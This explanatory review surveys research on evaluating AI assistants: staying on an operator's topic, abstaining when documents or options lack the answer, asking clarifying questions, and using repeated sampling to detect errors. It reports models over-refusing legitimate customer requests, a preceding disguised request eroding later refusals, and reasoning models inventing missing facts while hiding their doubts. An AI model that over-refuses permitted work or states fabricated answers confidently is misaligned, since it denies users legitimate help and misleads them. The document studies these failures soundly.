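The harmonic mean of the acceptance rate on in-scope requests and the refusal rate on the others stays close to the lower of the two. An assistant that accepts 99% of in-scope requests and refuses 30% of the others scores 2 × 99 × 30/129, or about 46%. The ordinary mean would be 64.5%, which is high for an assistant that answers most of what it should refuse. An assistant that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0, where the ordinary mean would give it 50%.

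But Lei and colleagues calculate R as the ordinary mean of the plain and disguised refusal rates, so a high rate on plain requests can still offset a low rate on disguised ones. Qwen-3 235B gets 64% for R, although it failed to refuse most disguised requests. A harmonic mean of all three columns would give it about 55% and Mistral 24B about 82%, widening the gap between them from 2 points to 27.

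Mistral may not deserve its lead, because it refused more than a quarter of the requests it should have accepted. How much harm this over-refusal does depends on what people ask. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 requests, of which 950 are in scope and 50 are disguised off-topic ones. At the rates in the table, Mistral would wrongly refuse about 255 customers and answer 12 off-topic requests. Most shops would prefer Qwen, which would wrongly refuse 9 customers and answer 36 off-topic requests.

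Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message. One version told the model to forget the text above, focus on the operator's instructions and then respond. It raised Llama-3.3 70B from 54% to 95% and hardly affected how the model handled requests it should accept. The other told the model to reduce the user's message to its simplest form before responding, and raised Llama to 77%. GPT-5 gained about 3 points with either version.

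The same additions made some assistants refuse far too many in-scope requests. With the "forget the text above" instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 57% of in-scope requests instead of 97%, and its overall score fell. Mistral 24B improved in English, but in Hindi its acceptance rate dropped from 67% to 19%. An operator would therefore have to test the fix on its own model, in its customers' languages, and with plenty of in-scope requests.

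Answering one off-topic request can also make a model more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues started a conversation with a disguised off-topic request that the model had previously answered, then sent another off-topic request. Llama-3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources helper, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic requests in fresh conversations but 53% when they followed the disguised request. Its refusal rate for disguised requests fell from 69% to 3%.

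Operators who can retrain a model have more options. Yunis and colleagues compared several on small open models and found that written instructions alone were not enough. In one experiment, Mistral-7B was supposed to accept six kinds of text classification and writing and reject everything else. The percentages below are rejection rates. Requests are "familiar" if they are of the same kinds as the rejected examples used in training, and "unfamiliar" otherwise.

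| Method | Off-topic, familiar | Off-topic, unfamiliar | In scope (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 70 | 42 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 95 | 28 | 1 |
| Circuit Breakers | 100 | 79 | 10 |
| Probe | 100 | 91 | 19 |

Fine-tuning trains the model to answer in-scope examples normally and to reply "I cannot answer that" to out-of-scope ones. In this experiment, it worked well on familiar requests but worse than plain instructions on unfamiliar ones. Circuit Breakers, a method from safety research, changes the model's internal processing of off-topic requests while trying to leave its processing of in-scope requests unchanged. A probe is a small separate classifier that uses the model's internal state to determine whether the model should be allowed to answer. The probe caught more unfamiliar requests than any other method, but it also had the worst over-refusal.

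Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best when the rejected examples were varied, so an operator should collect many kinds of off-topic requests. They also measured how well the model did the tasks it accepted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised that score from 0.25 to 0.46, while Circuit Breakers left it unchanged. This check matters because an assistant that refuses all the right requests still fails if its other answers get worse.

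Both studies leave out the cases on which graders are most likely to disagree. Lei and colleagues kept an in-scope request only if all three annotators agreed it was in scope, and the other study's exam questions are far outside a bank assistant's job. A request is much harder to classify when, for example, a customer asks how many titles the Yankees have won before buying a commemorative cap. Both studies also give a curt refusal the same score as one that tells the customer where to look.

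### When the supplied document doesn't contain the answer

Many assistants search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches along with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A match can be about the right subject and still not contain the answer.

In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2024) produced such questions in bulk. They had GPT-4o-mini list the main claims in a news article, then hid a third of the claims at a time and had the model guess what was missing. After several rounds, they discarded any guess that the article supported and turned the rest into questions. For example, an article about football injuries led to a question about why the Minnesota Vikings drafted Justin Jefferson in 2020, which the article doesn't discuss. People checked 216 questions and found that 95% were correctly labeled as in scope or out of scope.

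GPT-3.5, already an old model, reported missing information 14% of the time when told only to answer from the document, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 71% of the time. These figures rose to 61% and 92% with a second instruction, which told the models to reason step by step and to state explicitly when the document couldn't answer the question. Peng and colleagues attribute the larger models' gains to their reasoning ability, but some of the improvement may just come from the explicit instruction to report missing information.

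Their automatic grader fails any reply that attempts an answer at any point, even if the model later admits that the document doesn't support the answer. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to quote its evidence when the documents are sufficient. When the documents aren't sufficient, the model should say so, and it may also offer its best answer from memory. Their tests count a reply as wrong if it doesn't mention the missing evidence, even if the answer is true.

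Suppose the retrieved page describes Yankee Stadium but not the team's record, and the user asks how many World Series the team has won. The right answer is 27. Four possible replies would be graded as follows under the strict rule, the disclosure rule and a rule based only on factual accuracy.

| Reply | No attempt allowed | Disclosure required | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "27." | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
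| "The page doesn't say. From memory, 27." | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "The page doesn't say. From memory, 40." | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "The page doesn't say." | Right | Right | No answer |

There is good reason to mark the bare "27" wrong. Someone who asks a question about a document usually assumes that the answer came from it, and the bare reply gives them no reason to check elsewhere. A model that fills gaps from memory will be right about the Yankees but wrong about a refund policy that changed last month, and the user won't be able to tell from the replies which one is right. If the grader rewards the reply that happens to be right, training will encourage the model to keep filling gaps from memory, which also produces the wrong reply.

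On the other hand, the answer is true, and "lucky" may be the wrong word for it, because a model that has seen the figure thousands of times in training isn't guessing. A user who only wanted the number got it. If graders count this answer as an error, the score no longer measures how often the system is wrong. Two developers could then report the same "accuracy" even if one's system gives users false answers and the other's only omits its source.

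The disclosure rule seems right when the document is the authority, as with a contract, a medical record or a company's own policy. If the document is only an aid to finding a fact, two marks would be more informative, one for whether the answer is true and one for whether the reply is honest about its source. They would also catch the third reply in the table. Zhao and colleagues don't score answers from memory in training, to discourage reliance on memorised facts, so a model isn't penalised for adding a falsehood after the disclaimer.

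### Why a test of abstention needs answerable questions

A model that never answered anything would get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions. The percentages from Peng and colleagues above have this weakness, since they cover only out-of-scope questions.

Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds, and their results show how misleading a figure for only one kind can be. One of their test sets has 1,200 questions about scientific papers for which the system had found the evidence and 251 for which it hadn't. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the success rates on the two groups. Results are given as percentages.

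| Model | Right when evidence was found | Right when it wasn't | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustAlign-8B | 9.7 | 97.6 | 24.9 | 53.6 |
| ARENA-8B | 69.2 | 0.4 | 57.3 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-chat, no extra training | 69.3 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| GRACE-Qwen3-4B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 74.6 |

TrustAlign-8B did very well on the questions without evidence but got fewer than one in ten of the others right. ARENA-8B almost never said that evidence was missing. Its accuracy was higher than TrustAlign-8B's because most of the questions were answerable, but its balanced accuracy was lower. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained did well on both groups, though a general-purpose model with three worked examples in its instructions came within about 5 points of it.

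The choice of summary score also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. On a test with 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, a model that always abstains has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. A much more useful model that abstains on 60 of the unanswerable questions and only 5 of the answerable ones has a barely higher F1 of 73%. F1 does not count the answerable questions that a model rightly answers. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains and the share of answerable ones it answers. It separates the two models much better, at 50% and 77.5%.

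The answerable questions also have to resemble the unanswerable ones, or a model can pass by noticing superficial differences. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their pairs by deleting everything before the final question in a solvable math or science problem. To create training questions without evidence, Zhao and colleagues replaced any passage that contained the evidence with a distracting one and kept the other search results, so that the model couldn't simply learn to spot irrelevant text.

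### Unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.) has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, covering unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Across the 20 models tested, most of them from 2024, recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer to close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

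Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models from which they were made. Surprisingly, abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where that training concentrates. When they gave one of the reasoning models more room to reason, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. The models often invented the missing facts, and sometimes they included doubts in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

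Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports part of this account. It finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but still don't abstain.

The effect is not universal. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, five got worse at keeping to their assigned task, but two improved a great deal, including the 30B model, which went from 65% to 89%. This doesn't contradict AbstentionBench, because off-topic requests are a different problem from unanswerable ones. But it does suggest that the details of training matter more than whether a model reasons.

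The measurement is also somewhat uncertain. The judge in AbstentionBench is a small Llama model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time on replies from two models without reasoning training. Errors at the same rate on every model's replies would make a real gap look smaller, but if the judge misreads reasoning models' replies more often, the gap could be partly an artefact. Both reasoning models in the comparison are now old, and an instruction describing when to abstain improved even their results.

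Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested newer models in a way that rules out not knowing the answer as an explanation for failure. They took 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions with ten options each and noted which ones a model got right in all three runs. Then they deleted the correct option. The model could choose one of the nine wrong options or reply "ABSTAIN", which it had been told to do if no option was valid. A right answer was worth 4 points, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.

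GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10% of cases on questions it had solved every time. The figure was 19% for Claude Sonnet 5, 9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 46% for GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model. These figures don't give a fair ranking, because each is based on a different set of questions, the ones that model had solved.

The wording of the instructions made a big difference. When they gave only the scoring rule and didn't mention that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31% of the time. Changing the penalty made hardly any difference, possibly because all the penalties were mild. With 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, choosing an option is worthwhile if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. Even at −2, the strictest setting, the threshold is only a third. A model whose result isn't among the options might therefore reasonably pick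 the closest one, in case its arithmetic was wrong.

Mathematics is probably an easy subject for this test because a model can work out the answer and compare it with the list. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option in 42% of the cases it had previously solved, compared with 13% in mathematics. Kim and Jung warn against a direct comparison, partly because the mixed-subject questions started with only four options. Their measures also don't show how often the same instructions would make a model abstain when the right option is on the list.

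### Ambiguous requests with several valid answers

Unlike a question in the removed-option test, which has no right answer among those listed, an ambiguous question has more than one right answer. The simplest solution is to include them all in the reference answer. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) defines a task in which a system has to find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. For the World Series question, a complete response would be "Which team has won the most World Series? The New York Yankees" and "Which player has won the most World Series? Yogi Berra". More than half of the 14,042 questions in the paper's dataset, which were taken from a collection of real search queries, were ambiguous.

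A grader can accept any answer from a set of valid ones, so that "the Yankees" and "Yogi Berra" both get full marks. This is fair to a model that picked a different reading from the examiner, but it gives the same grade to a model that noticed the ambiguity and one that didn't.

A grader can instead give credit for each valid answer. "The Yankees" then has a recall of 0.5, because it covers one of the two valid answers, and a reply that names both has a recall of 1. Recall alone would reward long lists, so the grader also needs precision. A reply with ten names, including both valid ones, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, which gives it an F1 of 0.33, compared with 0.67 for "The Yankees" alone.

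*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) applies this idea by training a model to give up to five interpretations in one reply, each with its answer. The tests measure recall and whether the reply covers every valid answer. Listing only the answers did about as well on these measures, but a reply like "The Yankees, Yogi Berra" would puzzle a user unless it explained which question each name answers.

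Graders could also disagree about which answers are valid. If rings won as a coach count, Frankie Crosetti, who has 17, is a third valid answer. A strict grader would then give the two-answer reply a recall of two thirds, which most baseball fans would find absurd.

Some questions have no usable set of readings, so *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) leaves two kinds of question out of its scoring of replies. Open questions have unlimited valid answers, and questions such as "Who won?" are so incomplete that the only sensible reference reply is a general request for more detail. In such cases the model can't usefully list the readings and has to ask.

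### Grading a clarifying question

Most recent work grades a clarifying question by what happens next, because the question itself is neither right nor wrong. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) set out the basic sequence, in which a system detects the ambiguity, asks about it and answers after the user replies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a second model to simulate the user. This model is given the intended reading and explains it without revealing the answer. A judge then compares the assistant's final answer with the reference for that reading. For example, if a question could be about players or teams and the intended reading is players, "Yogi Berra" scores well and "the Yankees" doesn't, although both are valid answers to the original question.

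This method can blame a good question for a bad answer. A model might ask "Do you mean a team or a player?", learn that the user means a player and then name Joe DiMaggio. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) therefore also scores the user's reply on its own, by how much it raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the right answer:

credit = log P(right answer, with the user's reply) − log P(right answer, without it).

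Each of the two imaginary models whose answers split 70 to 30 can serve as its own reference model. For the model that is unsure what the user is asking, the reply "I mean a player" might raise the probability of Berra from 0.3 to 0.9, which gives a credit of log 3, or about 1.1. The other model had already assumed that the question was about players but was unsure which one. Its probability for Berra stays at 0.7, so the credit is zero, as it should be. The credit also depends on what the user meant. If the user meant teams and the first model's probability for the Yankees rose from 0.7 to 0.98, the same clarifying question would get a credit of only about 0.34.

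*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* adds a bonus for asking a clarifying question, but only when the request is ambiguous. Without a limit like this, a model could learn to ask about every request, which is a form of over-refusal.

Another approach is to charge for each question. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) gives 1 point for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and deducts a fixed cost, λ, for every question. If p is the chance of being right without asking and q the chance after asking once, asking is worthwhile when

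2(q − p) > λ.

Suppose 70% of people who ask about the World Series mean teams, and a model that asks will be right 98% of the time. It should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.56 points. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) uses a different scale in a system where one model describes images and another reasons from the descriptions. A right answer earns 1 point without clarification and 0.7 after it. On that scale, asking about the World Series would earn 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.686 on average, slightly less than the 0.7 from answering "the Yankees". The lower score makes sense for image descriptions, since a need for clarification means that the first description was incomplete. But when a question is ambiguous, the gap is in the user's wording, so it seems harsh to penalize the model for it.

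A grader can also look at the questions themselves. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards questions that don't ask for information already in the request, don't repeat one another and are ones the user could answer. For example, a programmer who reports a bug can say what they saw on the screen but may not know which part of the code caused it.

Graders could reasonably disagree about whether a model should ask a clarifying question or give an answer for each reading. With two short readings, as in the World Series question, giving both answers is quicker, which is why the table at the start of this section gives it the higher grade. But ambiguous questions often have more readings. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sampled 575 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and found an average of 4.3 readings per question. Four or five answers may be fine on a screen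 but tiresome when read aloud, and if each answer takes long research or a page of code, it is plainly better to ask first.

In practice, models rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie gave their sample to ten models, mostly from 2023 to 2025. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when the task was to answer, more than 95% of replies typically contained an answer. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made all the models more accurate and even less likely to ask.

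Su and Cardie conclude that models know about the ambiguity but don't show it. The evidence that they know is weaker than the percentages suggest, because many of the models also called a large share of unambiguous questions ambiguous. The second task also instructed models to answer the question, which did little to encourage them to ask for clarification. But the gap between 60% and 5% is too large for these two points to explain all of it.

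*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tests models in conversations of several turns. Most models handled more than 70% of cases correctly overall, but accuracy fell sharply at the second turn and again at the third. The usual mistake was to answer too soon, when the user's first clarification had still left something unclear. Larger models did better than small ones, while reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

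## What does asking the same question several times reveal?

Answers that change when someone repeats a question are wrong much more often than answers that stay the same. But models repeat some wrong answers every time, and that consistency makes those answers look trustworthy.

### The procedure

1. Write the question once, with any instructions that go before it, and don't change a word between repeats.
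2. Fix the sampling settings, above all the temperature. If a model's answers start with one of two names in a 70 to 30 split at temperature 1, the split at temperature 0.5 is about 84 to 16, so a measure of spread means little without the temperature.
3. Open a new session for each repeat and turn memory off, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. An engineer who tested four chatbots in 2026 left memory on at first, and the answers became artificially consistent.
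4. Choose the number of repeats. Five to fifteen is common in published work. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from five repeats 59% of the time and from ten repeats 35% of the time.
5. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
6. Calculate how spread out the groups are.

Grouping is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, since a short program can treat "26" and "26.00" as equal. For sentences, researchers usually have a second language model judge whether one answer implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. "Queen Elizabeth II" implies "Queen Elizabeth", but not the reverse, so a strict grouping separates them.

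These judgements are imperfect. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared them with a person's groupings of GPT-4o-mini's answers. On questions that drew several different answers, the automatic method agreed with the person on about 85% of pairs. Splitting one meaning into two makes a model look less certain than it is, and merging two meanings makes it look more certain.

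Rewording the question between repeats tests whether the answer depends on the wording. A model might answer "1912" ten times to one wording and "1932" ten times to another. Repeating either wording alone would show no variation, even though the model has no settled answer. Rewording can therefore expose errors that plain repetition misses, but it can also change what the question means. It is safer to repeat each wording several times and compare how much the answers vary within each wording with how much they vary between wordings.

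With web search on, the variation between answers comes not only from the model but also from which pages the search returns and which of them the model uses. Repeating a question with search on is the right test for someone who will use the system that way, but it is a weaker measure of what the model itself has learned. If five searches all find the same mistaken page, the model can give the same wrong answer five times.

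### Agreement rate, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of answers that fall into the largest group. It comes from self-consistency, a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make models more accurate. They asked a model to reason through a problem several times and took the most common final answer. The agreement rate is a rough measure of confidence in that answer.

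Measuring an agreement rate requires answers short enough to match. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, handles longer replies. It generates several more replies to the same request and checks each sentence of the first reply against each of the others. If a biography gives a birthplace that the other versions contradict, that sentence gets a poor score, while the rest may score well.

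Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in the same year, takes account of all the groups. Suppose ten invented answers to "Which player has won the most World Series?" include seven that name Yogi Berra, two that name Joe DiMaggio and one that names Mickey Mantle. With p as the share of answers in each group,

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits.

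The agreement rate here is 0.7, and it would still be 0.7 if the other three answers all named DiMaggio or if they named three different players. Entropy would be 0.88 bits in the first case and 1.36 bits in the second. It would be 0 bits if all ten answers matched and 3.32 bits if all ten differed.

How the examiner groups the answers can change the entropy a good deal. If three of the seven Berra answers used his full name, Lawrence Peter Berra, and the examiner failed to match them with the other four, the entropy would rise to 1.85 bits. The model would seem less certain only because it had used two names for the same man.

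The original version of semantic entropy weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, so in a 2024 *Nature* article Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that only counts answers, as in the example. Both versions tracked how often models hallucinated. McCabe and colleagues have since found that the two usually give similar results, so counting is usually a good substitute for users who can see only the replies.

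### Why a few answers understate the spread

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so the true entropy is 1 bit. Two repeats agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits with two repeats and 0.83 bits with five. It is too low on average because small samples tend to miss rare answers and make common ones look more dominant.

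Repeated queries are most likely to miss a meaning when a question has many possible answers. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the second most common meaning appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest appears less than once on average in ten answers.

Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species appear only once in the sample, there are probably more that haven't appeared at all. With n answers, of which f₁ belong to groups of one, the estimated coverage is

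C = 1 − f₁/n.

(Coverage here means the estimated share of meanings that the sample has caught, not the share of questions that a model answers.) In the baseball example only Mantle appears once, so C is 0.9. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.33 meanings in all. The corrected entropy is

−Σ C p log₂(C p) / (1 − (1 − C p)ⁿ).

Multiplying by C leaves some probability for unseen answers. The denominator is the chance that a meaning of that frequency appears at least once in n answers. Dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight, to make up for those the sample missed. The entropy rises from 1.16 to about 1.45 bits.

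This formula already existed in ecology. It fails when every answer is different, because C is then zero, and it makes no adjustment when no answer appears exactly once. McCabe and colleagues therefore estimate the number of meanings a second way, based on how strongly the implication-judging model links each pair of answers. They use the larger of the two estimates, or the second alone if every answer is different. In the baseball example, the result stays at 1.45 bits unless the second estimate exceeds 3.33 meanings.

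They tested this on five small open models, using the entropy calculated from 100 answers as a stand-in for the true value. The table shows the mean squared error of estimates from ten answers by Llama 3.1 8B, so lower is better.

| Question set | No correction | Ecologists' correction | McCabe and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading passages) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
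| POTATO (many valid answers) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

The new correction had the lowest error for every model on every question set. It can overshoot, as it did on three questions where Gemma 3 12B happened to give a very rare answer within the first ten repeats.

A better estimate of entropy doesn't automatically help find more wrong answers. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks answers, so a correction that raised every score equally wouldn't affect it. In these tests, corrected entropy ranked wrong answers better than uncorrected entropy, but the estimated number of meanings did at least as well without calculating entropy. Someone who only wants to know which answers to check could reasonably count the different meanings instead.

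Counting answers also can't show how likely the model was to give answers that the sample missed. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five answers to a question about whose coronation a march was written for. The distinct answers account for 80% of the model's total probability in one scenario and 40% in the other. Standard semantic entropy is the same in both, because it rescales the observed probabilities to add up to 100%. The paper's method includes the missing probability and gives 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 in the second. It needs the model's token probabilities, so it won't work with a service that returns only text.

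### How well does variability predict errors?

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts. The prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice exam questions and instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. Each model answered each prompt five times, and its most common answer counted as final.

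| Five answers | Cases | Final answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Any disagreement among the repeated answers was a strong sign of error. Entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.80 for Sonnet, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for Haiku and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77) because that model made few mistakes. Entropy worked far better on the constraint tasks (0.96) than on mathematics (0.68) or multiple choice (0.66).

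A system could abstain whenever the five answers disagree. In these tests, it would have answered 81% of the prompts, and accuracy would have risen from about 81% on all prompts to 90.5% on those it answered. It would have given up 38 right answers to avoid 61 wrong ones, which is worthwhile under the penalty rule if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.62 points. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested works on the same principle.

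Arana and colleagues report that accuracy and coverage didn't change for any entropy threshold up to 0.5. With five answers, the smallest possible disagreement is four to one, which gives an entropy of 0.50 (using natural logarithms), so no score can fall between 0 and that value. The unchanged results therefore follow from the number of repeats, although they take them as a sign that the method needs little tuning. Raising the threshold to 0.6 accepts four-to-one splits, which increases coverage to 94% and lowers accuracy to 84%. This implies that the majority answer in a four-to-one split was right a little less than half the time.

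They also found that their measure did about as well as semantic entropy, which was almost inevitable because the two calculations are nearly the same on tasks with short fixed answers.

Results for reasoning models are less encouraging. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They compared the agreement rate, the confidence that the model states alongside its answer, and the plain average of the two. The table gives average AUROC.

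| Score | Replies needed | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement rate | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement rate | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement rate | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Outside mathematics, agreement among about five replies worked as well as the confidence stated in a single reply. But combining both scores from only two replies worked better than using either score alone from eight. This is probably partly because two replies can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone leaves many ties, which stated confidence breaks.

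The averages hide some exceptions. In law, agreement among eight replies scored 0.668, well ahead of stated confidence at 0.594.

Del and colleagues suggest that repetition might add less for reasoning models because a model that generates and discards several candidate answers before it replies has already done some of what repeated sampling would do. When they ran one model with long and with short reasoning on the same token budget, the agreement rate was a much weaker signal with long reasoning.

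### The sports-league test

The engineer who had trouble with chatbot memory got a much more striking result in 2026, when he put 640 questions about eight sports leagues to Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. Half of them asked for a league's total playing time in hours in the season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. The models could search the web, and each answered this question five times per league in each of two runs.

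He scored accuracy by closeness, so an answer 3% away from the true figure counted as 97% accurate. Stability was 1 minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean. Across 64 sets of five answers, a straight-line fit on stability accounted for 94% of the variation in average accuracy (R² = 0.94). The models' stated confidence accounted for only 2% (R² = 0.02).

The other 320 questions were simpler, asking for the winning score in a league's final game, with web search off. When the engineer dropped the cases where a model had declined to answer this question, 52 sets remained and R² rose to 0.995. His explanation is that a model with no training data on a league may guess consistently, so its stability doesn't indicate its accuracy. ChatGPT-5-mini did this for the Finnish women's basketball league, where it repeatedly assumed too many games.

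Part of the straight line follows from the two formulas. Suppose four of the five answers are exactly right and one is off by a fraction d. Average accuracy falls by d/5. The standard deviation is

√(d²/5 − (d/5)²) = 0.4d

as a fraction of the true value. For small d, stability therefore falls by about twice as much as accuracy, whatever the model or the league. For example, one answer that is 30% too low brings accuracy down to 94% and stability to about 87%. Every set with one small error of this kind lies close to the same line.

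This happened for the National Football League, where ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok each gave the total length of the games instead of the playing time in one of five answers. These two sets of answers had much lower accuracy and stability than the rest, and such outliers strongly affect an R².

The formulas don't guarantee a straight line. If two of the five answers are off by d in the same direction, accuracy falls by 0.4d and the standard deviation is 0.49d, which gives a different slope. If all five are off by the same amount, accuracy falls by d and stability stays perfect. The close fit is therefore evidence that most answers were right and that a set of five with any errors usually had only one. This is useful to know about these models on this question, but it doesn't establish a general law connecting stability and accuracy.

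The filter has a weakness too, because it only works if the model sometimes declines to answer. Gemini 3 Flash always guessed, even about seasons after its training data ended, so the filter could not remove any of its answers.

The engineer checked his trend on data he hadn't used to fit it, and the largest error was 3.6 percentage points. But both halves of the data used the same question and the same eight leagues. He calls the work exploratory. He also warns that a standard deviation based on five answers is very sensitive to outliers, and that his measures suit only numerical answers.

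The 0.02 figure for stated confidence also needs care, because a model that reports 90% may mean a 90% chance of being exactly right, while the accuracy score measures how close the answer came. Stated confidence often did better than agreement in the results from Del and colleagues, so that figure isn't typical of models in general. An engineer with a numerical question can more safely conclude that scattered answers are a good reason to check the calculation, and that matching answers still need some independent support.

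### Errors that repeat

In the tests by Arana and colleagues, 40 of the 101 wrong final answers were identical all five times the question was asked, so no measure of spread across the repeated answers can detect these errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They count an error as self-consistent if a model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 further answers at temperature 0.5 are all wrong and mean the same thing. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors in which the answers varied, but about as many self-consistent errors, or even slightly more.

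They then tested four models on each type of error separately. Semantic entropy distinguished varying errors from right answers well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. On self-consistent errors, the range was 0.36 to 0.54. Some scores fell below 0.5 because these errors have almost no entropy, while right answers sometimes vary a little and so can look more doubtful than the errors.

This makes variability a weaker signal as models improve. AUROC averages over wrong answers, so the overall figure is roughly a weighted average of the figures for varying and self-consistent errors. Suppose a model makes 20 varying errors and 5 self-consistent ones per hundred questions, with AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.45. Its overall AUROC is 0.81. A better model that makes only 5 of each, with the same two AUROCs, has an overall AUROC of about 0.68, although it is wrong much less often.

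*SELFDOUBT* (2026) found that semantic entropy's AUROC improved less steadily with model size than those of three other methods for reasoning models. This fits the same account but could have other causes. Tan and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they used a temperature of 0.5, at which more errors count as self-consistent than at a higher temperature.

Asking a second model can reveal errors that the first consistently repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this low overlap to detect such errors, training one small classifier on the first model's internal state as it processed an answer and another on a second model's internal state for the same answer. With training and test questions from the same set, the first classifier alone reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86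 on self-consistent errors, and the two together reached 0.81 to 0.93. Someone without access to the models' internals can still put the question to a second model and see whether it agrees. The low overlap suggests that this would expose many self-consistent errors, though two models that learned the same popular myth will agree on it.

### Does later training narrow the spread?

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. This post-training could make answers more uniform without making them more accurate.

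For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 70% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the other half, and gives the same wrong answer to each question the rest of the time. Its accuracy is 50%. If training then makes it give its more common answer to each question 99% of the time, accuracy rises to 99% on the first half and falls to 1% on the second, so the average is still 50%. But a user who repeats a question will now almost always see the same answer, with no sign of the earlier uncertainty.

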